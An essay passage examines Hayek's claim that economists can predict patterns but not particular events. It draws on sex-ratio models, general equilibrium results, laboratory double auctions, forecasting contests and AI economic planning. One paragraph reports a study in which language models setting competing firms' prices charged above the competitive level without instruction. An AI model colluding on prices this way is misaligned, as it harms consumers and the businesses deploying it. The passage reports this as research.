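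A standard example in biology is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother. If males are rare, the average male therefore has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce mostly sons have more grandchildren. Sons become more common until the advantage disappears. The reverse happens if females are rare. The argument shows how an even ratio could arise in beetles or in seals, but it does not explain why any particular seal is male.

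Nobody can refute Fisher's sex-ratio argument by counting animals, because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The model becomes testable when a biologist claims that a real species meets those assumptions. One of them is that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay eggs in the same host and their young mate there before leaving, so sons mostly compete with their own brothers. W. D. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that if *n* mothers share a host, the proportion of sons should be (*n* − 1)/2*n*. With two mothers, a quarter of the offspring should be sons, and the proportion should approach one half as *n* grows. A single mother should produce just enough sons to mate with her daughters. Biologists later found that the proportion of sons does rise with the number of mothers.

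The wasps broke Fisher's pattern, but Hamilton could say which condition had failed and what should happen instead.

### Blaming the conditions

Economists are often less careful when they blame a failed prediction on unmet conditions. If tin becomes scarce but its price stays the same, an economist can say that a government has capped the price, that buyers have long contracts, or that the market has not had time to adjust. If economists can always find another excuse, no observation can prove the prediction wrong.

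Scheall replies that this is true of every science. A zoologist who believes that all swans are white can explain away Australia's black swans by claiming that the climate there makes bird watchers see colours in reverse. Popper accepted that no disproof is conclusive, since someone can always question the observation. Scheall says that only a prediction of degree 1 escapes the problem, but this holds only because he defines such a prediction as one that rests on a complete theory and precisely measured facts. In practice, even an astronomer who gets the time of the full moon wrong can say that her clock was wrong.

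So scientists in other fields can also make excuses for failed predictions, but this is a bigger problem in economics. The astronomer can check against another clock. A market has many more conditions that could have failed, and economists can seldom repeat the events to find out which did. Hayek conceded some of this in 1964. He wanted theories to be as easy to refute as possible, but he thought scientists who studied complex subjects would have to accept theories that were harder to refute. Moldoveanu's introduction to *The theory of complex phenomena* calls this a "hard choice" between insight and a narrow reading of Popper.

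An excuse for a failed prediction is a good one if it rules out something new. For example, in the early 1980s the world had too much tin, yet the price stayed high. An economist could have blamed the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries that bought tin to support the price. Anyone could check that the Council was buying, and the excuse implied that the price would fall once the buying stopped. The Council ran out of money in October 1985, and within months the price had roughly halved. If the price had stayed high, the economist would have needed a second excuse, and people would have been right to lose patience.

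The economist had to name the condition before the Council collapsed, but did not have to predict the month. Hayek rarely listed such conditions for his own predictions. Scheall counts them as part of the missing theory, because a full theory of an order would include how far the facts and connections can change before the order gives way to another one, or to none.

### Kirzner and the claim that people learn

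The most important condition for Hayek's predictions about markets is that people discover and correct their mistakes. In his 1936 address, he called this an empirical claim and said that economists' statements about the real world get their empirical content from assumptions about how people learn.

Israel Kirzner, who studied under Mises, argues in *On the Method of Austrian Economics* that this puts the Austrian school in a difficult position. Its members, he notes, criticise statisticians who look for constants in economic behaviour, on the grounds that nobody can predict what people will come to want, know or expect. But if learning is that unpredictable, economists have no basis for saying that mistakes will shrink, that profits will be competed away, or that a price will move one way rather than the other. They can still explain what people are trying to do. Kirzner imagines a Martian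 who studies a commuter through a telescope and can predict when a body will enter a moving box, without realising that someone is catching a bus to work. An economist who gives up the claim that people learn in predictable ways has the opposite problem, since she knows why the commuter is running but not whether he will catch the bus.

The charge of emptiness is therefore conditional. Pattern predictions about markets are empty if economists refuse to commit themselves on how people learn.

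Kirzner later tried to avoid this problem by deriving the tendency from the nature of human action. According to Liberty Matters' *Is a Market Process Theory Purely Based on the Logic of Choice* (2017), he argued in 1979 that people who act with a purpose are bound to be alert to opportunities for gain. If the same good sells at two prices, somebody will tend to notice and profit by closing the gap. Kirzner thought Hayek had confused this general tendency with the accidents of how it works out in particular cases. He admitted that people may miss the price difference or learn the wrong lesson from it.

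That admission removes most of the argument's content. If prices converge, the tendency was at work, and if they don't, people failed to notice the opportunity. Another contributor to Liberty Matters (2017) objects that the claim means little if its defenders set aside every disturbing force that would falsify it, and adds that people who seize an opportunity can also push a market further from equilibrium. Buyers who join a bubble, for example, are alert to gain but can make the mispricing worse.

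Hayek's own version is easier to defend, because it could turn out to be false. The economist Robert Jensen tested something close to it on the coast of Kerala, in southern India, where fishermen used to sell their catch at the nearest beach without knowing the price at others. Mobile phones arrived between 1997 and 2001. Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that the spread of prices between beaches, measured as the standard deviation relative to the average, fell from 60–70% to 15% or less. Fishermen had been throwing away 5–8% of the catch for lack of buyers, and this waste ended. The spread might not have fallen if fishermen had ignored the price information or all gone to the same beach. Hayek was less interested in such work than his argument required. Liberty Matters points out that in the same address he doubted whether empirical investigation would teach economists anything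 new about learning.

### How little the equations forbid

Walras's equations for a whole economy, which Hayek took as his model of a pattern theory, may still rule out very little even if everyone knows all the prices and chooses sensibly. In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out what such equations rule out.

If every household has stable, consistent tastes, the total of what they would all want to buy and sell at each set of prices always has a few properties. The total stays the same if every price doubles, because only relative prices matter. The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they offer to sell. And small changes in prices do not make demand jump. Sonnenschein asked whether the total had to have any other properties, and the answer was no. Leaving aside prices close to zero, some set of ordinary households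 could produce any pattern of market demand with those properties, provided there are at least as many households as goods.

A change in price also changes who is rich. When tin becomes more expensive, the owners of tin mines have more to spend. If they like things made of tin, total demand for tin may rise with its price. The theory therefore allows several different equilibria in the same economy. It doesn't even guarantee that a scarcer good will be more expensive, so Hayek's prediction about tin does not follow from the equations he admired.

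The best reply is that these results concern an observer who sees only market totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory rules out more if the observer also knows each household's income. A village with two goods and two households is enough to show how. The figures for the village and for one household, Anna's, are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples in the village (kg) | 2 | 10 |
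| Bread in the village (kg) | 10 | 2 |
| Price of apples | 1 | 2 |
| Price of bread | 2 | 1 |
| Anna's income, all spent | 9 | 9 |

Nobody recorded what Anna bought, but she can't have bought more than 2 kg of apples in year 1, so she spent at least 7 on bread and bought at least 3.5 kg of it. At year 2 prices, no basket she could have bought in year 1 costs more than 7.5. So in year 2 she could have bought her old basket again with money to spare, but she chose a different one. The same calculation in reverse shows that in year 1 she could have bought her year 2 basket with money to spare, and didn't. Nobody with steady tastes would do both, so the theory rules out these prices, at which the scarce good is the cheaper one.

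This solves the theory's logical problem, but it helps Hayek less because the observer now needs to know every household's income, and Hayek thought that nobody could collect such facts for a whole economy.

Another solution is to assume more about people's tastes. If a rise in one price always increases demand for every other good, the economy has only one equilibrium, and a good that people want more of becomes more expensive. Hayek's tin example has this property because tin users switch to substitutes. His prediction is sound where goods are mostly substitutes, and he should have listed that among its conditions.

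### Prices that never settle

An equilibrium may also exist without the market ever reaching it. Herbert Scarf, an American economist, gave a simple example in 1960. Three people each own one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and has no use for extra of one without the other. In the same way, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. If all three prices are equal, everyone can have half a unit of each good they want, and nothing is left over.

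If prices start at 2, 1 and 1, the first owner has an income of 2 and buys two thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The second buys half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, and the third buys a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Total demand for good 1 is exactly 1 unit. Demand for good 2 is 7/6 units, more than the supply, so its price rises. Demand for good 3 is 5/6 of a unit, less than the supply, so its price falls.

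If each price keeps changing in proportion to the shortage or surplus, the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay fixed. Here the sum of squares is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the product is 2. At equilibrium the prices would be equal, so each would be √2, and the product would be about 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices can't reach equilibrium. They move in a loop, and each good in turn becomes the most expensive.

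Scarf's rule is the one Lange gave his planning board, so the example is as much a problem for Lange as for anyone who trusts markets. The cement board found its price because it dealt with one good at a time and builders could switch to brick. Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz had proved in 1959 that the rule leads to equilibrium when all goods are substitutes. Scarf's three people want their goods only in fixed combinations, which is nearly the opposite of that condition.

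Nobody has shown that real economies meet the condition. Kirman (2016), in *Complexity and Economic Policy*, writes that economists have simply assumed, and never proved within their standard model, that people left to themselves will organise into a satisfactory state. This weakens the case for Hayek's confidence in the market more than it weakens his account of prediction. A prediction that prices will move in a loop is also a pattern prediction, and a fairly strict one. When Charles Plott and colleagues had people trade in a version of Scarf's economy, prices did circle in the direction the theory predicts.

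A defender can also say that Hayek never believed in Scarf's rule, under which nobody trades until the prices are right. In Hayek's markets, people constantly trade at prices that are somewhat wrong, and learn from what happens. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi developed this reading in a 2017 article on Hayek and the "market algorithm". They treat a market as a procedure in which many people follow their own rules with a little local information, and prices result from their dealings. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles and Sethi hold posts, quotes Kirman as saying that researchers can now model many of the mechanisms Hayek described. The three do not accept Hayek's case for leaving markets alone, since a procedure can run without a planner and still give bad results.

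Their reading makes the theory easier to refute, because a modeller has to write down who can trade with whom, what each trader sees and how each one responds. She can then run the program thousands of times and list the outcomes that never occur. This gives her a prediction about markets with those rules, which is much narrower than a claim about markets in general. It may also be wrong, since real traders may follow other rules. But if a real market does something that no run produced, she at least knows she has a mistake to look for.

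## Are patterns easier to predict than particular events?

Hayek's claim that patterns are easier to predict than particular events is partly true by logic. A forecast that a price will settle between $82 and $86 is at least as likely to come true as a forecast of exactly $84, because the first is right whenever the second is. The important question is whether people can correctly predict patterns that still rule out a great deal. For markets, the best evidence comes from experiments, because an experimenter can decide what each trader wants and so knows what the theory predicts.

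### Markets in the laboratory

In *Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the American economist Vernon Smith reported on a series of small markets for an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card showing the most he could pay for a unit, and each seller had a card showing her cost. Buyers and sellers called out prices, and anyone could accept. Economists call this a double auction because both sides name prices. Each trading period lasted five to ten minutes, and then everyone started again with the same card.

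One of these markets had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers' costs covered the same range. At a price of $2, six buyers would want to buy and six sellers to sell, so the theory predicts six trades at $2. Nobody knew what was on anyone else's card. According to 1Cademy's *Vernon Smith's Experimental Results Supporting Competitive Equilibrium*, trading came close to the prediction even in the first period, and by the fifth period prices clustered around $2, with six trades.

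The theory does not specify who will trade with whom. Six buyers and six sellers can pair off in 720 ways, and all of them fit the prediction.

But Smith knew more than Hayek's economist would. He had dealt the cards, so he could calculate the $2 price. Someone who had not seen them could predict only that the price would settle where the number of units people wanted to buy equaled the number offered for sale. In a laboratory, the experimenter can check whether that pattern forms because he has the numbers an outsider lacks.

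Twenty years later, in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982, reprinted 1991), Smith called the idea behind these results the "Hayek hypothesis". Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, state it as the claim that people can realise the gains from trade even if information is scattered, traders can influence prices and nobody directs the market. Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence and found strong support for the hypothesis.

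Economists measure the result by efficiency, the share of the possible gains that traders achieve. In the market with 22 traders, the best set of trades produces a total gain of $7.50. If a seller with a cost of $2.25 sells in place of one with a cost of $1.75, the gain falls to $7, and efficiency is 93%.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues asked whether the hypothesis holds outside the laboratory. Their main evidence comes from the economist John List, who ran markets on the floor of sports memorabilia conventions. Twelve professional dealers sold at their own tables, and twelve visitors walked around and bargained with them. List told each person only their own value or cost. Seven trades were enough to capture all the gains from trade. Efficiency averaged 90% over 90 trading periods and rose to 95% in the third to fifth rounds. Children under 13 averaged only 69%, although children who were already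 frequent traders reached 89%.

Some results went against Hayek's expectations. He thought experienced, alert traders made markets work better, but List's markets were least efficient (82%) when both sides were experienced and most efficient (93%) when the buyers were experienced and the sellers were not. List ran only one session of each kind, so this is weak evidence. In other sessions, List and a colleague let four sellers meet in private, and some groups raised their own profits while lowering the total gain.

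Researchers in this field usually treat 90% as a large share of the gains, but Al-Ubaydli and colleagues call that figure arbitrary, and Hayek never gave one. The choice of threshold matters because many markets fall short of 90%. In thousands of double auctions that economics teachers ran in class with a standard computer program, efficiency averaged only 81.5%. On average, the first price in a period was about 15% above the prediction, and prices then settled at around 1.7% above it. Most of these students earned no money for trading well, and most classes stopped after one or two periods. Still, prices matched the predictions much better than efficiency did, so it is too simple to say that "the pattern" held.

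Hayek also cared more about whether markets did better than planners than about how close markets came to 100%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest letting a committee set prices in an experimental market, and varying what the committee knows and what it gains from getting the prices right. That experiment would be much closer to Hayek's dispute with Lange.

### Traders who bid at random

Hayek thought markets settle because people learn from their mistakes. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that could not learn.

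Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the idea came out of a course on computerised trading. Students first traded by hand in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers, where the theory predicted a price of $82–86. Prices soon settled in the low eighties. Then each student wrote a program to trade. The programs had little in common, but prices still moved from near $100 into the predicted range, with larger swings than when the students traded by hand.

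The students wanted their teacher to compete too, so Sunder and Dan Gode wrote a one-line program and ran twelve copies of it. Each seller offered a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value, so the only rule was that they couldn't trade at a loss. The programs had no memory and didn't try to get a good deal. Prices varied more than they had among the students, but they still ended up near $82–86, and efficiency was about 99%, virtually the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

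The rules of the auction explain this. Traders may not trade at a loss, so a buyer who values the good at $150 can bid $120, but one who values it at $60 cannot. Since the highest bid gets priority, the buyers with the most to gain tend to trade first, and so do the sellers with the lowest costs. The remaining traders have values and costs closer together, which leaves less room for prices to vary. When Gode and Sunder dropped the rule against losses, prices scattered widely and did not converge.

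If all prices between $0 and $200 were equally likely, a forecast of $82–86 would rule out 98% of them and carry about 5.6 bits of information. That is a lot for a prediction that holds for students, their programs and random bidders. It is also good evidence for Hayek's claim that people can predict some features of a market while knowing very little about how traders think.

But the experiment weakens the case for his explanation. If prices converge among programs that can't learn, convergence among people does not show that they learned. People may well learn, and may have to in markets where conditions keep changing, but a double auction with fixed values is a poor place to test whether they do.

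The random traders also need favourable conditions to make a market efficient. Sunder reports that in a simple market with many low-value buyers, efficiency can be as low as 50% if everyone gets only one round of bids, whereas repeated rounds keep it above 81%. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that when traders can't keep drawing new prices, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning helps a great deal.

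Another problem, which Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten pointed out in 1997, is that random traders find the right price only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $100 and three buyers each value the good at $150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to $100. Random traders can trade at any price between $100 and $150, so their average price stays well above $100. Every deal still produces the full gain of $50, so the prediction about efficiency holds even though the prediction about price fails.

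### Bubbles and AI traders

Smith himself found a market where the usual pattern does not hold. In 1988, Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade a share that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 periods. In a typical design, the dividend was equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, which averages 24 cents. The traders knew this, so they could work out that a share was worth about 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start, and 24 cents less after every period. Prices should have fallen steadily, but in 14 of 22 experiments they rose far above the share's value and then crashed.

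Buyers can resell a share, unlike the good in Smith's earlier markets. A trader who knows that a share is worth $2 may still pay $3 if she expects someone else to pay $3.50. In an essay also called *Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Holt contrasts the "remarkable regularity" of the earlier markets with the irregular behaviour of markets for assets that people can hold and resell.

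Economists who had seen only the earlier experiments would have predicted the wrong pattern with some confidence. They were missing no data, since they knew the traders, the auction rules and the value of the share, but they were wrong about the mechanism. This is what Scheall calls a "theory problem". Bubbles turned out to be fairly regular, and they still occur, though less often, when traders are experienced. *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders* reproduces them with simple programs by adding some structure to Gode and Sunder's random bidders. Researchers can now predict that this kind of market will often produce a bubble, but they first had to see the old prediction fail.

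AI traders can change the pattern again. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into a type of market where human traders produce bubbles. The models differed from one another less than human traders do, and they mostly priced the asset near its true value, so a prediction based only on studies of people would have overestimated the bubble.

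In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by contrast, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had a few language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Many market patterns depend little on who is trading, but nobody should assume this holds for a new kind of trader without testing it.

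### What happens to one child

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, tested how well teams could predict outcomes for individual children and families. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child and had collected nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave these data to 160 teams, along with information about how half of the children and their families were doing when the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the rest, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

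The predictions were poor. The organisers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the squared errors are 20% smaller than those from predicting the average, so the typical error is only about 11% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

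To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed parents and children from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), including some children whose grades had been much better or worse than predicted. Some of the error came from events after the last survey, which no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded. Some came from things that researchers hadn't asked about but could have, or had measured poorly. The rest came from the models, which were trained on only a few thousand families. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to stay hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

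This sounds like Hayek's ball game, where the facts would be enough to predict the outcome if anyone had them. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to drawing firm conclusions about the future from such results, because a failed prediction shows only that an outcome is hard to predict from a particular set of information. They distinguish two kinds of error, one that better data or models could remove and one due to real randomness, and argue that nobody can measure the second until the first is gone. They also say that newer work with administrative records and children's essays is starting to reach high accuracy.

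Yan and Rahal are right about the logic, but it also follows that we can't promise more data will remove the error if we don't know how much of it is random. Someone who has to make a decision about a child now has only today's prediction, which is poor.

They also give an example that fits Hayek well. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when. The person and the available facts are the same in both cases, but the first question is less specific.

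However, not every successful prediction about a group supports Hayek's claim. A statistician can predict the average grade of 1,000 children much better than the grade of one child, mainly because separate pieces of luck cancel out. This is Weaver's disorganized complexity, whereas Hayek's claim concerned the organized kind. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to his. In some systems, interactions can make a disturbance grow or fade, so researchers can work out the overall statistics of the system's responses but can't predict its response to any single disturbance.

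### Forecasting contests

Professional and serious amateur forecasters of news events do much better than the Fragile Families teams, and AI systems have now caught up with many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with AI programs on the forecasting website Metaculus. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

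Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. A team of all 274 programs did much worse than a team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result. Several AI systems were statistically tied overall with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In early results on questions that the institute generates from data series such as share prices, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters. One system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events. But the institute last polled the superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since.

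Hayek's contrast between patterns and particular events leaves no obvious place for forecasts that give a particular event a probability, such as a 70% chance that a company will file for a share sale by March. A forecaster with only some of the facts can often do better than a guess. Even in a ball game like Hayek's, a bookmaker who lacks most of the facts can offer sensible odds, especially if one player is better than the other.

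The contests don't show that particular events have become easy to predict, either. AI systems have matched the best people, who are often wrong. The questions also tend to resolve within months, and Yan and Rahal note that someone's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. An average score over many questions can be reliable even when the answer to any one of them is uncertain.

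One criticism of ForecastBench fits Hayek's argument that prices bring together knowledge that no single person has. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters can see the current market price, so a forecaster who simply copies it makes a natural comparison. *The copier line*, from August 2026, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. But prices in these markets bring knowledge together by forecasting particular events, which is a little awkward for Hayek's theory of prediction.

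### When the coarse picture follows its own rule

In all these cases, some of the facts were missing or the theory was uncertain. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied systems in which all the facts were known and the theory was certain. Their paper *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 256 possible rules.

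Some of these rules produce such complicated behaviour that nobody knows a general shortcut, so you have to run every step to find the colour of a cell after a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a blurred version of the row might follow a simpler rule. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without using the cells inside them.

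Rule 146 shows how this can work. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step in only two cases: it and both neighbours are black now, or it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Most starting rows produce an irregular pattern. We can group the cells into blocks of three, look only at every third step, and call a block dark if all three of its cells are black.

Three neighbouring cells can all be black after one step only if those three cells, and the next cell on either side, were all black before. Anyone can check this by trying the few possible colourings. A dark block must therefore have come from nine black cells, or three whole blocks, three steps earlier. So a block will be dark at the next look, three steps later, only if it and both neighbouring blocks are dark now. A stretch of ten dark blocks shrinks to eight, then six, and is gone after five looks, whatever the colours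 of the cells in the other blocks.

This prediction is exact, but it becomes less informative over time. A block that isn't dark could have any of seven contents. Once the dark stretches have disappeared, the coarse description stays the same forever, so it is no use to someone who cares about the cells underneath, which may keep changing in complicated ways. People can always make a system look predictable by choosing a description that leaves out whatever is hard to predict.

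Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules. One of them is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30, well known for producing a random-looking pattern. They searched only blocks of up to four cells, so larger blocks might work. Still, someone who faces a new complex system can't assume that a useful coarse description exists or will be easy to find.

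Hayek thought people could predict only patterns because they lacked facts. In these automata, an observer can have every fact and the complete theory and still benefit from a coarse description, because working out the details takes too long.

### Hayek's prediction about unemployment

In his December 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek made a pattern prediction about unemployment. Many governments had tried to keep unemployment low by increasing total spending. Hayek argued that the new money entered the economy at particular points and drew workers into jobs that could last only while the money kept coming, perhaps in ever larger amounts. He concluded that substantial unemployment was "bound to occur" as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. He did not say how many people would lose their jobs or in which industries.

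Events in the early 1980s fit this well. In the United States, consumer price inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, while unemployment rose from under 6% in 1979 to 10.8% at the end of 1982. In Britain, inflation fell from 18% to under 5% over the same three years, and unemployment roughly doubled between 1979 and 1983.

But other theories also predicted the rise in unemployment. Milton Friedman had argued in 1968 that governments could hold unemployment below its normal level only by letting inflation accelerate. When inflation slowed, workers who still expected rapid price rises would ask for higher wages than employers would pay. Keynesian economists, whose policies Hayek was attacking, also expected a deep recession if governments cut spending or made borrowing expensive, because firms would sell less. The rise in unemployment therefore gave little reason to prefer Hayek's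 theory to the other two.

To tell them apart, economists had to look at why people were out of work. Hayek attributed unemployment to workers being in the wrong jobs. If he was right, industries that inflation had expanded should shrink while others look for staff, and job vacancies should stay high even as unemployment rises. If the cause was instead a fall in spending across the economy, vacancies should fall as unemployment rises.

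David Lilien found in 1982 that American unemployment tended to be high when employment was growing at very different rates in different industries, which seems to support Hayek. Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz replied in 1986 that a general fall in spending would have the same effect, because it hits carmakers harder than hospitals. They found that job vacancies had usually fallen when unemployment rose. This is evidence against Hayek's explanation being the main one, though some workers may still have been in the wrong jobs.

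Hayek said in the lecture that his theory would be false if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and no unemployment followed. This makes the theory falsifiable, but the money supply is hardly ever constant, so economists have had few chances to run this test. He also admitted that nobody could measure how far actual wages and prices were from the ones that would clear the market, and that the rival theory had better statistical evidence, though he thought it was false.

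The fall in American inflation from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023 is harder to reconcile with Hayek's theory, because unemployment was 3.6% in both months. A defender could answer that this inflation was short and came partly from disrupted supplies, whereas Hayek was writing about many years of monetary expansion. That is a reasonable condition, but the lecture doesn't say how long an inflation has to last before unemployment becomes unavoidable. Without that figure, an economist in the summer of 2022 could not have used the theory to predict whether millions of people would soon lose their jobs.

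## Could an AI planner gather the facts that human planners lack?

An AI system that planned an economy would need many of the facts that Hayek thought nobody could collect. It would have to compute a plan, collect the facts that people already have, acquire their tacit knowledge, and learn things that nobody knows until people trade and compete. Computers dealt with much of the computation decades ago, and AI is making progress on collecting facts and acquiring tacit knowledge. The last task is the hardest to assess.

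### Computing the plan

Lange returned to the debate shortly before his death, in "The Computer and the Market" (1967). Masala (2024), in *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason*, quotes his new answer to Hayek, "so what's the trouble?" Lange argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as an old-fashioned calculating device that was slow and whose prices might never settle. He acknowledged that some problems might be too big for any computer, and that planners would still have to compare their forecasts with what consumers actually bought.

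In the early 1990s Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, estimated how long the computing for a planned economy would take. Their planner starts with a list of goods for people to consume and works out how much of everything the economy must produce to supply them. This is complicated because industries use one another's products. In an invented example, making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and producing a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for tools and pit props. The planner has to deliver 95 tonnes of steel to final users. Making it takes 47.5 tonnes of coal, which takes another 4.75 tonnes of steel, which takes about 2.4 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal.

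Cockshott and Cottrell did the same for 10 million products, an estimate of the number in the Soviet economy. The textbook way of solving that many equations would have taken a fast computer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. But most products need at most a few hundred direct inputs, so nearly every entry in the table is zero, and a program can skip the zeros. With 100 inputs per product and 20 rounds of additions, the same computer would finish in 17 minutes. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* also presents a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the economy.

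So Hayek's 1935 objection, that nobody could solve the equations in a lifetime, no longer applies to a plan of this kind. But the calculation is simpler than the one Mises had in mind. It assumes there is only one way of making each product, so a planner can't use it by itself to decide whether a new railway is worth the iron. Comparing production methods takes more computing, especially for all-or-nothing projects like railways, though a planner doesn't need the perfect answer, and markets don't produce it either.

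The calculation also needs someone to supply the recipes and the target of 95 tonnes. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed to get the recipes from a network of cheap computers, with a spreadsheet for each enterprise. They thought it unreasonable to expect a planner to know in advance what people would buy, so their targets depended on what shoppers bought. Shops would raise the price of whatever was running out, and the planner would make more of any good whose price rose above the labour it took to produce.

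### Collecting facts that already exist

Large firms have had a smaller version of this problem for a century. During a downturn in 1924, General Motors discovered that its head office had no reliable figures for car sales, according to a history quoted in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024). The company's president, Alfred Sloan, hurriedly arranged for dealers to send reports and paid another firm for data on new registrations. Davidson, who argues that AI cannot make central planning work, takes this to show that a company can't plan without information from outside markets. But Sloan lacked a count of cars sold, and he got one by improving the reporting.

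Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how central managers, who could see the sales of every item in every store, came to decide what each store stocked and in what quantity. In Hayek's 1945 example, a shipper knew which steamer was half empty, and a distant office had no quick way to find out. Today the office can look this up immediately in a tracking system. Hayek was right that central planners lacked this kind of local knowledge, but much of it is now in databases.

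A planner that has such facts can do very well in a simulation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examined a program that creates imaginary economies with 150 industries and lets a planner and two kinds of market run each of them. The program scores the results on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, and combines the scores into a single loss, where lower is better. Over ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The planner also won in all five economies the program had set aside as a further test.

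Fernández Salguero warns that none of this shows planning is better. The program scattered 140 firms at random over the 150 industries. In a typical economy, 61 industries had no firm, and no new firm could enter them however high the price went. The planner worked from the full table of which industries need which inputs, and it also got a correction based on hidden local information. Its demand figures were off by only about 3% on average. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner did. Four of the five kinds of economy in the further test had already appeared in the first ten.

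The program also contains an accounting error. In the steel example, the planner makes 100 tonnes and the coal mines use 5, but the program counts all 100 as available to final users.

The most dramatic result came from a simulated fuel shortage, where about 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% under the ordinary market. But the planner had a rule that raised the supply of essentials towards 94% of demand, while the market had no rationing or emergency reserves, so the comparison mostly shows that an emergency rule helps. The simulation also gives the planner most of the facts, and Hayek had already conceded that planning would work in that case. A fairer test would make the planner learn firms' production recipes from the firms themselves, which might lie about them.

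The program does include a test of lying, in which people who exaggerate their needs are penalized and end up worse off. The penalty works because an auditor already has a separate, fairly accurate estimate of each person's needs. A planner with sensors or sales records may have such estimates, but one that relies on people's own word has the problem Hayek raised against Lange in 1940, when he asked how anyone would check the managers' costs.

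### One report or a conversation

Even honest people may have too much to report. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) proved how much this matters when everyone sends the centre just one message before it decides.

Suppose Ana would take flat 1 or flat 2, Ben would take only flat 1, and each may name one flat. If Ana names flat 1, the centre can house only one of them, although there was room for both. If the centre can reply that flat 1 is in demand, Ana will name flat 2. In the method that Dobzinski and his colleagues studied, the centre replies with a price. Each time someone claims a good, its price rises slightly, and anyone who has lost out looks for a better deal at the new prices.

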